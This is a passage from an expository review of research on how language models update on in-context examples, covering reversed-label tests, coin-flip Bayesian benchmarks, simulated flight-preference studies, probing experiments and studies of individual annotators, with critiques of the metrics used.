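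The paper also includes a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. Given labelled examples of private messages between two of the paper's authors, the model had to work out which of them had written a new message. Every Llama 2 model did better than chance, and the larger ones were more accurate. This is probably the closest of these experiments to learning a taste, because the model may have learned in pretraining how people's writing differs in general, but it can learn how these two people write only from the examples.

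Models also learned reversed labels well enough to follow them more often than not. But they stayed less certain than with normal labels, and the gap did not appear to narrow with more examples. A sentence in the prompt explaining the reversal helped at first but eventually made no difference. The labels "A" and "B" took longer to learn than the normal labels but less time than the reversed ones, regardless of which letter stood for "positive".

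A narrow prior would only delay the change in the model's predictions. The levelling off leaves a lasting gap, which suggests that the updating itself weakens as the prompt grows.

Another of their experiments may explain this. They showed models equal numbers of normal and reversed examples in different orders, and the predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. If early examples lose influence as new ones arrive, the total evidence affecting the prediction stops growing, and so would the model's confidence. An assistant that gave more weight to recent examples would adapt quickly to a traveller whose taste had changed, but it would make poor use of old bookings when a traveller's taste had stayed the same.

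*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses a formula in which each new example can count for less than the one before. The evidence for a new rule, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α lies between 0 and 1. When α is zero, every example counts in full. When α is one half, it takes four times as many examples to get twice the evidence. The formula closely predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B in a test with financial news, where the experimenters rotated the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" (the correlation was 0.96 on data held back from the fitting). The model eventually switched to the rotated labels. The formula implies that more examples always help, though by less and less, whereas at a true plateau they would stop helping. A prompt of limited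 length may not hold enough examples to distinguish the two.

### Recognition and learning during pretraining

The balance between recognition and learning changes during pretraining as well as with model size. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured recognition with random labels and learning with arbitrary symbols, using saved copies of models from sixteen points during pretraining, plus the finished versions. They defined competition as one of the two improving while the other got worse, each by more than one percentage point. In some models this happened more than half the time. Models with more intense competition over the whole of pretraining tended to be worse at using ordinary examples once finished, with a correlation of −0.59. Competition was milder in larger models.

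These results are weaker evidence for a real rivalry than they appear. Two unrelated quantities that rise and fall at random also move in opposite directions about half the time. The study covers at most eleven models, so a correlation of −0.59 could be chance.

Their practical result is more convincing. The copy of a model that was best at recognition was usually not the one best at learning, and combining the two copies' answers improved performance. Two small models combined this way could beat a single model more than twice their total size. The finished model a developer releases may therefore not be the version that was best at learning from examples.

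### A metric that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025) makes the strongest claim that small models cannot learn reversed labels, in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model on every task. Krishna Kumar takes this as proof that a few examples cannot override the usual meanings of labels in such models.

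The rate doesn't show whether a model follows reversed labels, because an answer counts towards it only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one. If the true label of a review is "positive", the reversed label is "negative", and no answer can match both. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the reversal perfectly or ignored it.

In the same study, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was 92.5 percent accurate when given eight correctly labelled film reviews from a standard collection. When the labels on the eight examples were reversed, its accuracy was 47.4 percent, and the other 52.6 percent of its answers followed the reversed labels. On a second collection of film reviews, 51.6 percent of its answers followed the reversed labels. Very roughly, the usual meaning of "positive" and "negative" influenced this model as much as eight examples that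 contradicted it.

Answers that split about evenly could come from a model that has half learned the new rule, one that is confused, or one that follows the reversal fully in some prompts and not at all in others, which an average would hide. The version of the model without instruction training gives some evidence of learning. It followed the reversal on 63 percent of the first collection and 59 percent of the second, more than guessing would produce. On the first collection, its accuracy against the original labels was 83 percent after two reversed examples, 66 after four and 37 after eight. The largest drop came between four examples and eight, where the experiment stopped. Other models followed the reversal much less often, with Gemma 3 4B doing so on only 18 percent of the first collection.

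Tasks with more than two labels make it easier to tell learning from confusion. In these tasks, Krishna Kumar moved every label one place along, so an article about sport might be labelled "business". A model that has learned the new rule should choose the shifted label, while a confused one should spread its mistakes over all the wrong labels. The table shows how the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B answered after eight examples.

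| Task | True label | Label under the new rule | Each remaining label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Topic of a news article, four labels | 44% | 21% | 18% (average) |

The new rule clearly stands out from the other wrong answers only in the first row, and even that may partly reflect mistakes the model tends to make anyway. On these tasks, accuracy seems to have fallen mostly because the examples weakened the model's confidence in the usual labels without teaching it the new ones.

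Other studies of small models have mixed results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters learned reversed labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. But it measures improvement as examples are added, and a model that starts by getting nearly every reversed item wrong can improve a lot just by becoming unsure. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped the answers "yes" and "no" in a reasoning task and found that models did very poorly when they only saw examples in the prompt, and significantly better when they were also fine-tuned on the examples.

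### Larger and newer models

Almost all the large text models in these experiments date from before 2024. Few label tests have been published on the large models of 2026, and hardly any on models that reason at length before they answer. A reasoning model would probably do well with a consistent reversal, since it can write down that the labels look swapped and then apply the swap. The trend with size also suggests this, but there is too little published evidence to confirm it.

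The nearest recent evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to violate expectations. Models often say that a three-legged peacock has two legs, for example. Giving a 235-billion-parameter model sixteen examples with correct answers, some ordinary pictures and some edited, raised its accuracy by 27.2 points on edited pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on edited pictures. Versions with 8 billion parameters or fewer gained less, and shuffling the labels made little difference to them, so the link between size and learning appears to hold in newer models.

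The examples raised the large model's accuracy at counting legs by 29.4 points on edited animals but lowered it by 6.3 points on normal ones. This is the same kind of trade-off as in the travel example, where helping travellers with a rare taste meant that some of the others no longer got a good recommendation.

In the peacock test, unlike a reversed-label test, the picture contains the correct answer, and the examples only have to make clear that the question is about what the picture shows. When models lacked the ability to begin with, as in counting between eight and sixteen simple shapes, examples gave no consistent help. The result suggests that examples can help a model that can read the evidence but fails to use it. It is weaker evidence about whether a large model can learn a new rule.

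### From labels to tastes

Someone who calls every good film "negative" is misusing the word, not expressing an unusual taste in films. Hardly anybody writes like that, so pretraining gives this usage a very low prior probability. By contrast, ordinary text often describes people who pay more for a better flight. The prior against an atypical taste should therefore be much weaker than the prior against a reversed label, and fewer examples should overcome it.

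*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* provides some direct support for this. In its main experiments, the examples were yes-or-no answers that a person with a particular outlook would give, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Llama 3.1 8B needed substantially more examples to adopt the rotated sentiment labels than to answer like such a person, and the 70-billion-parameter version began to match the outlook after only a few examples. The comparison is imperfect because the sentiment task had three labels instead of two, and because taking on an outlook is not quite the same as predicting what somebody else will choose.

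A judgment about taste, however, is usually weaker evidence than a reversed label. Suppose that only one prompt in a million reverses its labels, and that labels are otherwise 95 percent reliable. Each reversed label then multiplies the odds of a reversal by 19, so a correct Bayesian needs only five to conclude that the labels are probably reversed. The traveller's taste was far more common, at one person in twenty, but inferring it took eleven bookings when the more expensive flight was also the fastest. A model could therefore pass a reversed-label test easily and still be slow to infer the preferences of a person whose choices have several explanations.

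Shuffling and reversing labels mean something different when the labels are a person's choices. Shuffling someone's ratings simulates a person with no consistent taste, which is why researchers can also use it to measure what a model assumes about annotators. Reversing the ratings simulates a person with the opposite taste, who may well exist. If that person is rarer than the original one, a correct reasoner will need more evidence to recognise them, so a difference between a model's results on the original and reversed ratings does not by itself show an unwarranted override.

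The number of examples also matters. Most of these experiments used sixteen or more, while the traveller has made three bookings. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the small models did about as well with eight randomly labelled examples as with eight correctly labelled ones.

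## Experiments in which the correct update can be calculated

In most of the label experiments, nobody knows how many examples should change a model's answer, because that depends on how likely the unusual rule was initially. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing the situation, for example by choosing a coin's bias or a population of travellers. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what a correct reasoner would predict after each observation, and compare a model's predictions with the result.

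### Coin flips

Gupta and colleagues studied the simplest case, a biased coin, using open models (whose weights anyone can download), mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They gave the models texts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads before it was shown any flips. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, even when the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads. Instruction-trained models adjusted more to the stated rate, especially when it was 0 or 100 percent.

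Actual flips had more effect than the statement. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips brought them closer still, but some error remained even after a hundred. Model size made no clear difference within a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

To find out how much each flip counted, Gupta and colleagues used a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 percent after fifty flips. The averaging formula with α and β, which gives every flip full weight, did not match the models' predictions. A version in which older flips gradually lose weight fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. For each new flip, it multiplies α and β by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, then adds one to α for heads or to β for tails. The latest flip therefore counts as one flip, the flip before it as γ, and the one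 before that as γ². However long the record, all the flips together cannot count for more than

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The table gives γ and this limit for the three models that Gupta and colleagues tested both with and without instruction training.

| Model | Without instruction training | With instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | γ = 0.49, limit 2.0 flips | γ = 0.31, limit 1.4 flips |
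| Llama 3.1 8B | γ = 0.88, limit 8.4 flips | γ = 0.47, limit 1.9 flips |
| Mistral 7B | γ = 0.69, limit 3.2 flips | γ = 0.91, limit 11.2 flips |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction-trained models generally discount more, though Mistral went the other way.

When the limit is 1.9 flips, the latest flip has more than half the total weight. Suppose a traveller has booked the cheap flight for years and then books one expensive flight. Under the formula for the instruction-trained Llama, the estimated chance that the next booking is also expensive would be 53 percent. The one expensive booking would outweigh all the earlier ones, which is the opposite of an override.

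A limit on the evidence could also prevent it from ever overriding a default, but only if the default keeps its full weight. Suppose the default gives the expensive flight a 30 percent chance and counts for 30 judgments, while the bookings can never count for more than 8.4. Even an endless run of expensive bookings would then raise the prediction to only 45 percent. In Gupta and colleagues' formula, however, the discount applies to the default too. With γ at 0.88, a default that starts out counting for 30 judgments counts for about 8 after ten flips and almost nothing after fifty.

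Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' deviations from Bayes' rule to poor priors rather than faulty updating. This is hard to reconcile with their own discount, under which the prior has almost no influence by the hundredth flip. The error that remains then must have another source. For example, a prediction that depends on a few recent flips will fluctuate, and a model may favour the word "heads" however many flips it has seen.

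The discount may also be partly a product of the experiment, because forgetting the early flips is sensible if a coin's bias really does change halfway. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead used coins with a fixed bias and gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a hundred flips, one per message. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger ones often overshot, approaching 0 or 100 percent for coins that landed on heads a quarter or three-quarters of the time. Putting all the flips in a single prompt visibly changed the small models' predictions, so the weight a model gives a judgment can depend on how it is presented. Samanta and colleagues therefore consider the close match that Gupta and colleagues found "highly circumstantial".

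The models may have estimated the coin's bias better than the overshooting suggests. The researchers asked them to "Predict the next flip" and took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate of the bias. If a coin lands on heads three-quarters of the time, "heads" is the best prediction for every flip. A model could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if its estimate of the bias was accurate.

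### Predictions that should not drift

Falck and colleagues looked for something more basic than the right number, namely whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another. Their test uses the martingale property. Predictions have this property if the probability of an outcome is the same for the next observation as for any later one, given the data so far:

P(next observation = z | data) = P(k-th observation from now = z | data)

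In the example with two types of traveller, a correct reasoner who has seen three expensive bookings gives the fourth a 55 percent chance of being expensive. Suppose the reasoner makes up a fourth booking, adds it to the record and predicts the fifth. The prediction rises to 66 percent if the invented booking is expensive and falls to 41 percent if it is cheap. Weighted by their chances of 55 and 45 percent, the two predictions still average 55 percent, because an invented booking contains no information about the traveller. A model whose average prediction changes has learned something from its own inventions, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

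They illustrate the danger with a trial of a headache drug on 100 patients. Halfway through, the company has a language model generate the 50 missing results and uses them to decide whether to stop early. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast can depend on the order in which it fills in the patients' results, even though that order carries no information about the drug.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 flips and then generated more, up to 200 times. One check compared the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half, and another examined whether neighbouring flips were more closely related than distant ones. They ran the same checks on a true Bayesian model to see how much variation chance alone would produce.

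When the continuations were 25 flips long, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with invented patient records that linked fever to a disease.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Strictly speaking they are right, but they also accept that small deviations are inevitable, because nothing in a language model's design enforces the martingale property. Long continuations are an especially harsh test. If a model had a 1 percent chance of starting to drift at each flip, it would do so in 22 percent of the short continuations and 63 percent of the long ones. An assistant predicting one booking from three others has far fewer chances to drift.

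Passing the test also doesn't show that a model uses all the evidence or has a reasonable prior. Under Gupta and colleagues' discount, each new prediction is a weighted average of the old prediction and the latest flip. If the model generates that flip itself, the flip matches the old prediction on average, so the new prediction does too. A model that forgets nearly everything but the last two flips would therefore pass both checks. A Bayesian model with an absurd prior would also pass them.

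A third check is better at detecting models that forget earlier flips. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin should halve each time the number of flips quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the correct rate.

Calling a model "roughly Bayesian" on this evidence means that its predictions move towards the data and stay fairly consistent over a few dozen observations. Such a model may still give older judgments less weight, and its prior may not fit any particular person.

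### Five choices by 624 simulated travellers

Preferences are harder to infer than a coin's bias because each choice can have several explanations. In the flight study by Qiu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026), each simulated traveller has a weight between −1 and 1 for each flight feature. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for low fares. The traveller multiplies each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, by its weight, adds up the results and takes the flight with the highest total. These preferences are simple, in that no traveller cares about stops only on long journeys or has a budget above which nothing else matters.

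Because there are only 624 possible travellers, Qiu and colleagues could build an assistant that follows Bayes' rule exactly. It first treats all of them as equally likely and, after each choice, rules out everyone who would have chosen differently. It then averages the remaining travellers' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest on those averages.

After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested each assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. They also had 720 people take the assistant's role for 48 of the travellers.

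| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B learned the most, but after five rounds it had only reached the level the Bayesian assistant reached after one. None of the other models gained more than seven points. The human participants weren't much better, and they too tended to fall back on price. One traveller mainly wanted to leave early and didn't care about the fare, yet in the third round 60 percent of participants recommended the cheapest flight.

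All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models would do better. Current models probably would, since Filbry and colleagues found that models break Bayes' rule much less when they can reason at length and run code.

### Why Gemma stayed at 37 percent

Follow-up experiments suggest that Gemma's prior being too strong for five choices to overcome was only part of the problem. Qiu and colleagues extended the conversation to 30 rounds, which should be enough to overcome a prior that is merely too narrow, but Gemma still scored 37 percent. Telling it to think step by step raised the score to 39 percent.

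They then put the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the traveller into the prompt, so that Gemma no longer had to infer anything. Gemma scored 38 percent. Even perfect learning would therefore have helped it little, because it could not reliably use a description of someone's preferences to choose a flight. This failure to turn a belief into a recommendation is the last of the five causes of an override.

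Gemma had also learned more about the traveller's preferences than its recommendations showed. Qiu and colleagues asked it to rate those preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from its ratings, using the same rule as the Bayesian assistant. The flights chosen this way were right 48 percent of the time, more often than the ones Gemma recommended directly. The same method raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 51 to 57 percent, though Qwen's fell slightly. Asking a model to rate someone's preferences and calculating the recommendation with ordinary software can therefore work better than asking the model for a recommendation directly, at least where preferences are this simple.

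Gemma's prior still affected its accuracy. Qiu and colleagues measured how far each traveller's weights lay from the average of Gemma's stated prior, a distance that ranged from 0 to about 2. Gemma's accuracy was about 10 points lower for each additional unit of distance. The Bayesian assistant, whose prior favoured no particular weights, showed no such decline. Because Gemma scored only 4 points above guessing overall, it probably did no better than guessing for the most atypical travellers.

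Qiu and colleagues also followed one of these travellers through all five rounds. At first both assistants did poorly. The Bayesian assistant gradually inferred the traveller's real preferences, while Gemma kept giving high probabilities to preferences that the choices had already ruled out. When the researchers picked sets of flights that revealed as much as possible about the traveller, the Bayesian assistant's accuracy became almost perfect, but Gemma's did not change.

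### Learning from guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to do better, using ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 travellers. In one version, the assistant in these conversations always recommended the flight the traveller went on to choose. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian assistant's guess, which was often wrong, especially in the early rounds.

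The guesses were the better teacher. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

This is likely because the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the model cannot know, so it can learn little from that answer. The Bayesian guess depends only on the choices so far, and a model can learn how those choices lead to the guess. Random mistakes did not have the same benefit. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45 percent.

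Whichever kind of training Gemma received, its accuracy also no longer fell as a traveller's preferences moved away from the model's prior. But this is partly because the training conversations included every kind of traveller equally often.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the training with Bayesian teachers that started from different priors, to see how much the teacher's prior mattered. After five choices, Gemma reached 76 percent with the teacher that treated all travellers as equally common, which was correct for this population. It reached 71 percent with a teacher that had Gemma's own stated prior, and 66 percent with one that had the opposite prior. A wrong prior in the teacher therefore lowered the score by five to ten points, even though the model had learned to update. That is a moderate drop compared with the 39-point gap between the best-trained Gemma and the untrained one.

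The training carried over to other tasks. Without any training on hotels, Gemma recommended the right hotel 66 percent of the time if it had learned from guesses, 53 percent if it had learned from correct answers and 37 percent with neither. The last task used real products from a shopping site, and shoppers wanted things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Gemma scored 73, 61 and 54 percent, in the same order, and 84 percent when trained on the shopping task itself. Qwen did about equally well on shopping with either kind of training.

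The shopping result matters most in practice. Nobody can build an exact Bayesian assistant for shopping, because that would require listing every preference a shopper might have. But a model can learn to update in a simplified setting and apply some of what it learned in a more complex one.

### What a model infers and what it uses

Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to examine the flight models. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting something else from these numbers, in this case the Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the traveller. If the predictions are accurate, the numbers contain information about those beliefs, whether or not the model uses it.

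The probes recovered a good deal about the traveller's preferences from both trained versions of Gemma but almost nothing from the untrained version, although the untrained version's stated beliefs had been somewhat informative. The probes can only detect information in a simple form, so they may have missed some in the untrained model.

Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the beliefs their probes had decoded into the Bayesian assistant's decision rule. For the version of Gemma trained on correct answers, this raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant from 69 to 78 percent, so that model contained information about the traveller that its recommendations didn't use. For the version trained on guesses, agreement rose only from 84 to 86 percent, so it was already using nearly everything the probes could find. Llama showed the same pattern, but in Qwen the two versions had about equal amounts of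 unused information.

To test whether the models act on these beliefs, the researchers overwrote them by replacing part of the model's internal state with a typical state from conversations in which the traveller clearly liked, say, high fares. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when Bayes' rule required it and stayed the same when it did not. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50 percent. The version trained on guesses scored 77 percent, and the version trained on correct answers scored 52 percent. Copying beliefs from the first model into the second raised the second's score to 61 percent, so better beliefs explain only some of the difference. The effect was largest in Gemma and almost absent in Qwen.

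Neither trained version of Gemma did worse when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the earlier choices. In the coin experiments, by contrast, recent flips had the most influence. The model trained on guesses was still overconfident, giving its top-ranked flight an average probability of 74 percent, compared with 46 percent for the Bayesian assistant.

Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap in a film recommender, between inferring a viewer's type and using it to predict ratings. They used real film ratings to define four types of viewer and described each type to the models by its average ratings. They replaced titles and genres with neutral labels so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the films. After each of 50 ratings by a new viewer, the model had to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film.

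Larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement with the correct probabilities and 100 means none, the distance was 61 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 45 for the 70-billion-parameter one. But the larger Llama was worse at predicting the rating, with a distance of 53 compared with 28 for the smaller one. Naming the viewer's likely type in the question helped some models a little.

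Part of that distance is unavoidable because the correct calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings, while the models had only the averages. This doesn't explain why the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which had the same information. Overconfidence might explain it, since the larger models also overshot with coins.

### Real travellers

Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people act as the travellers. Each participant rated their own preferences and then chose among three flights in each of five rounds. Before seeing any of a participant's choices, the untrained models already made far better recommendations than guessing would, but their recommendations didn't improve afterwards.

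The models did well because most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights, and the models' default predictions already fit those preferences. To confirm this, Qiu and colleagues selected the simulated travellers whose preferences matched ones that real participants had stated. The untrained Gemma was right about 60 percent of the time for this group, compared with 37 percent for the whole simulated population. Its accuracy was higher because its default predictions fit this group better, although it had learned just as little about them.

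A developer who tested Gemma only on real users could therefore conclude that it adapts well to people even though it does not adapt at all.

The simulated population misleads in the opposite direction. Expensive tastes are as common in it as cheap ones, so almost any override there is unwarranted, but many of the same recommendations would have been correct for the 500 real participants. The 44-point gap between Gemma and the Bayesian assistant measures how badly Gemma learns, but it greatly overstates how often ordinary travellers would get a wrong recommendation as a result.

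Real people were also less consistent than simulated ones, and their choices matched their stated preferences only about 60 percent of the time. The exact Bayesian assistant does poorly with inconsistent choices because it permanently rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with even one choice. If every choice had an independent 60 percent chance of matching, the assistant would still consider a person's stated preferences possible after four rounds only 13 percent of the time. The models trained on this assistant's guesses did better with real people than the assistant itself, apparently because they treated a conflicting choice as evidence against a set of preferences without ruling it out.

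To set this inconsistency aside, Qiu and colleagues also scored the recommendations against what people had said they wanted. The untrained Gemma scored highest of the assistants before seeing any choices, but its score fell as it saw more of them. The version trained on guesses started lower and finished highest. Its advantage was greatest with people whose choices nearly always matched their stated preferences.

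A fairer standard for real travellers would be a Bayesian reasoner that starts from the population prior and allows for inconsistent choices. Qiu and colleagues' assistant does neither, so their results with people cannot show how many of the untrained models' overrides this reasoner would also have made.

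## Studies of real annotators and survey respondents

With real people, nobody can calculate the correct update, because nobody knows every preference people hold or how common each one is. Researchers can still show a model some of a person's judgments and test how well it predicts the rest. Many of these studies use annotators, people who label texts for research. One annotator may make hundreds of judgments, such as whether a comment is angry or a reply is ironic, and other people may reasonably disagree with many of them.

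### Measuring the pull of the default

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, had models name the emotions in tweets and Reddit comments. A text could express several emotions or none, so each answer was a set. One of their similarity scores divides the number of emotions in both sets by the number in at least one. "Anger and sadness" and "anger and fear" share one emotion out of three, so they score one third.

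Chochlakis and colleagues showed each model 5, 15 or 25 labelled texts, then compared its answers with the correct labels and with the answers it gave when the labels in its prompt were shuffled. They treat the shuffled-label answers as the model's prior, and call the similarity to them the prior's pull. If a model's answers are closer to its shuffled-label answers than to the correct labels, the prior's pull is stronger than the evidence.

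The models' answers usually stayed close to their defaults, especially in larger models. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters stayed closer to its default than the 13-billion version did, and GPT-3.5 stayed closest. GPT-3.5 did almost no better with correctly labelled examples than with shuffled ones. Even with 85 examples in the prompt, its answers on the tweets were closer to its default than to the correct labels.

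The labels were not simply random. A much smaller model did better than every language model in the study, by more than 50 percent on the Reddit comments. Some of the same researchers had developed it earlier and trained its weights on labelled texts. GPT-3.5 could also handle the format, since its score almost doubled when Chochlakis and colleagues replaced the labels in its prompt with its own default answers and scored it against those.

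They explain the effect of size by supposing that larger models have stronger priors, which a few examples cannot overcome. This seems to conflict with the reversed-label experiments, in which larger models were better at following evidence against their priors. But a reversal is a single rule without exceptions, which a capable model can spot quickly. The emotion labels combined several annotators' votes and follow no short rule, so even a good learner might stay near its default after 25 examples.

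Part of the models' apparent pull toward their default answers may come from how it was measured. The larger models' default answers varied less from one prompt to the next, and a model with steadier answers will match its own defaults more closely, whatever it learns. The comparison is also uneven, because perfect agreement is possible with a model's own answers but not with a crowd's labels. GPT-3.5's failure to improve on shuffled labels is stronger evidence than this pull.

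### Why step-by-step reasoning did not help

Examples that contain only labels don't show why an annotator chose those labels. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) therefore added a written explanation to every example and had six models explain each answer before giving it. The models labeled emotions or moral themes in Reddit comments.

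Explanations greatly improved the smallest model's performance on emotions but barely helped the best models. They did not improve performance on moral themes. The researchers then shuffled the explanations as well as the labels, so that a comment could appear with an explanation written for a different one. When the larger models were given proper explanations, their answers were closer to those they gave after the shuffled explanations than to the correct labels.

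The models also kept writing sensible explanations when the examples were scrambled. Human judges found GPT-4o mini's reasoning about emotions plausible and relevant in 95 percent of cases with proper examples and 89 percent with scrambled ones. The model evidently relied on a way of reasoning about emotions that it already had, and needed the examples only to indicate the format.

This suggests why reasoning failed here when it helps so much in mathematics. The answer to a mathematical problem follows from the problem, so thinking about it longer helps. Only the examples show how a particular group of annotators uses the word "anger", but the models reasoned mostly about the Reddit comment. A model that first compared the examples with one another might do better. The result may not apply to many current models, which have had extensive training in reasoning, whereas the six models in this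 study imitated short explanations.

### Eleven annotators, one at a time

Combined labels may be hard to learn because they mix different annotators' judgments. If Ann and Ben outvote Carl on one comment, and Ben and Carl outvote Ann on the next, the majority label follows Ann's understanding of anger in the first case and Carl's in the second. A model can reasonably treat such labels as noise.

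In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving models one annotator's labels at a time. The five annotators of moral themes and six of emotions were in groups of two or three who had labelled the same comments. Within a group, the prompts therefore contained the same 45 examples in the same order and differed only in the labels. The researchers obtained the model's prior for each annotator by shuffling that annotator's labels.

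Even with 45 examples, the model better predicted annotators who were closer to its prior. The correlation was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

In seven of the twelve combinations, annotators who agreed less with the combined labels tended to be closer to the model's default, and in four the opposite was true. The combined labels were among the hardest to predict. A developer who checked only whether a model served minorities well could therefore miss the people it served worst, who may usually side with the majority.

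The evidence for this is thin. Only two of the seven correlations were significant, and so was one of the four in the other direction. Each correlation also rests on five or six people. The researchers tested each person three times with different examples and counted each test as a separate data point. Three tests of one annotator give less information than tests of three annotators, so the significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence.

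Researchers found that one annotator of moral themes applied the label "authority" whenever a comment mentioned an authority figure, while the others used it more sparingly. If models learn anything from a person's labels, they should learn this habit.

The models partly picked up the annotator's habit in using the label "authority". The researchers scored each label with F1, which is 1 if a model applies the label exactly where the annotator did and 0 if it never gets one right. With proper labels instead of shuffled ones, the score for "authority" rose in 11 of 12 tests, on average from 0.19 to 0.30. The highest score was 0.40, so the models were far from reproducing the habit. Half of the tests also included written explanations that made the habit explicit, which is more help than a user's choices alone would give.

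For comparison, Chochlakis and colleagues chose "equality", a label for which they had noticed no habit. They describe its gains as small, with some large drops, but it too rose in 9 of 12 tests, by an average of 0.05. The models gained about twice as much on "authority", where the annotator had a clear habit. The annotator's frequent use of "authority" gave the models more examples to learn from, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because the shuffled prompts contained the label just as often.

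### Whether the largest gains are arithmetic

Annotators far from the prior ended up with worse predictions, but they also gained the most from having their labels in the prompt. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that models tend to boost the opinions they disagree with. That would be reassuring for people with atypical preferences, but some of the pattern follows from how the researchers calculated the gain:

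relative gain = (final score − default score) / default score

The default score is also the measure of how close the annotator is to the prior. Percentage gains are calculated from that same score, which can by itself produce a correlation between the gain and closeness to the prior. If examples raise an annotator's score from 0.10 to 0.15, the gain is 50 percent, but the same increase from 0.40 to 0.45 is a gain of 12.5 percent.

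Chance errors have the same effect. Suppose every annotator's true score is 0.30 by default and 0.35 with examples. With about a hundred comments and randomly shuffled labels, the measured default score might be 0.25 for one annotator and 0.35 for another. Examples would then appear to raise the first annotator's score by 40 percent and the second's not at all. Some of this error cancels because both scores use the same comments, but it would be safer to measure closeness to the prior on a separate set of comments.

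Some of the larger gain is probably real, but even a real gain would not show that models treat atypical people well. In the averaging formula, if the default is worth 10 judgments, 45 judgments move the prediction 82 percent of the way from the default to the person's record. If the record is 50 points from the default, the prediction moves 41 points and remains 9 points off. If the record is 10 points away, it moves 8 points and remains 2 points off. The atypical person gains more but still gets the worse prediction, even though the formula gives everyone's judgments the same weight. Testing whether a model gives some people's judgments less weight would require comparing the share of the gap between default and record that it closes for each person.

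### What instruction training does to steering

All the models in the annotator study had received instruction training, which might itself make a default harder to change. Sorensen and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. They tested steering, as opposed to bringing out a skill the model already has, with Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks consist of one person's responses, such as survey answers, ratings of texts or preferences among chatbot replies.

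Accuracy was significantly lower after instruction training in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly higher in 7. Two of those 7 involved people's preferences among chatbot replies, which is close to what instruction training teaches. But on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. Instruction training made the models worse at using examples to move away from what they would otherwise have said, but not worse at using examples in general.

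In the World Values Survey task, the models saw up to 21 of a person's other answers.

| Model | Accuracy before instruction training | Accuracy after | Loss before | Loss after |
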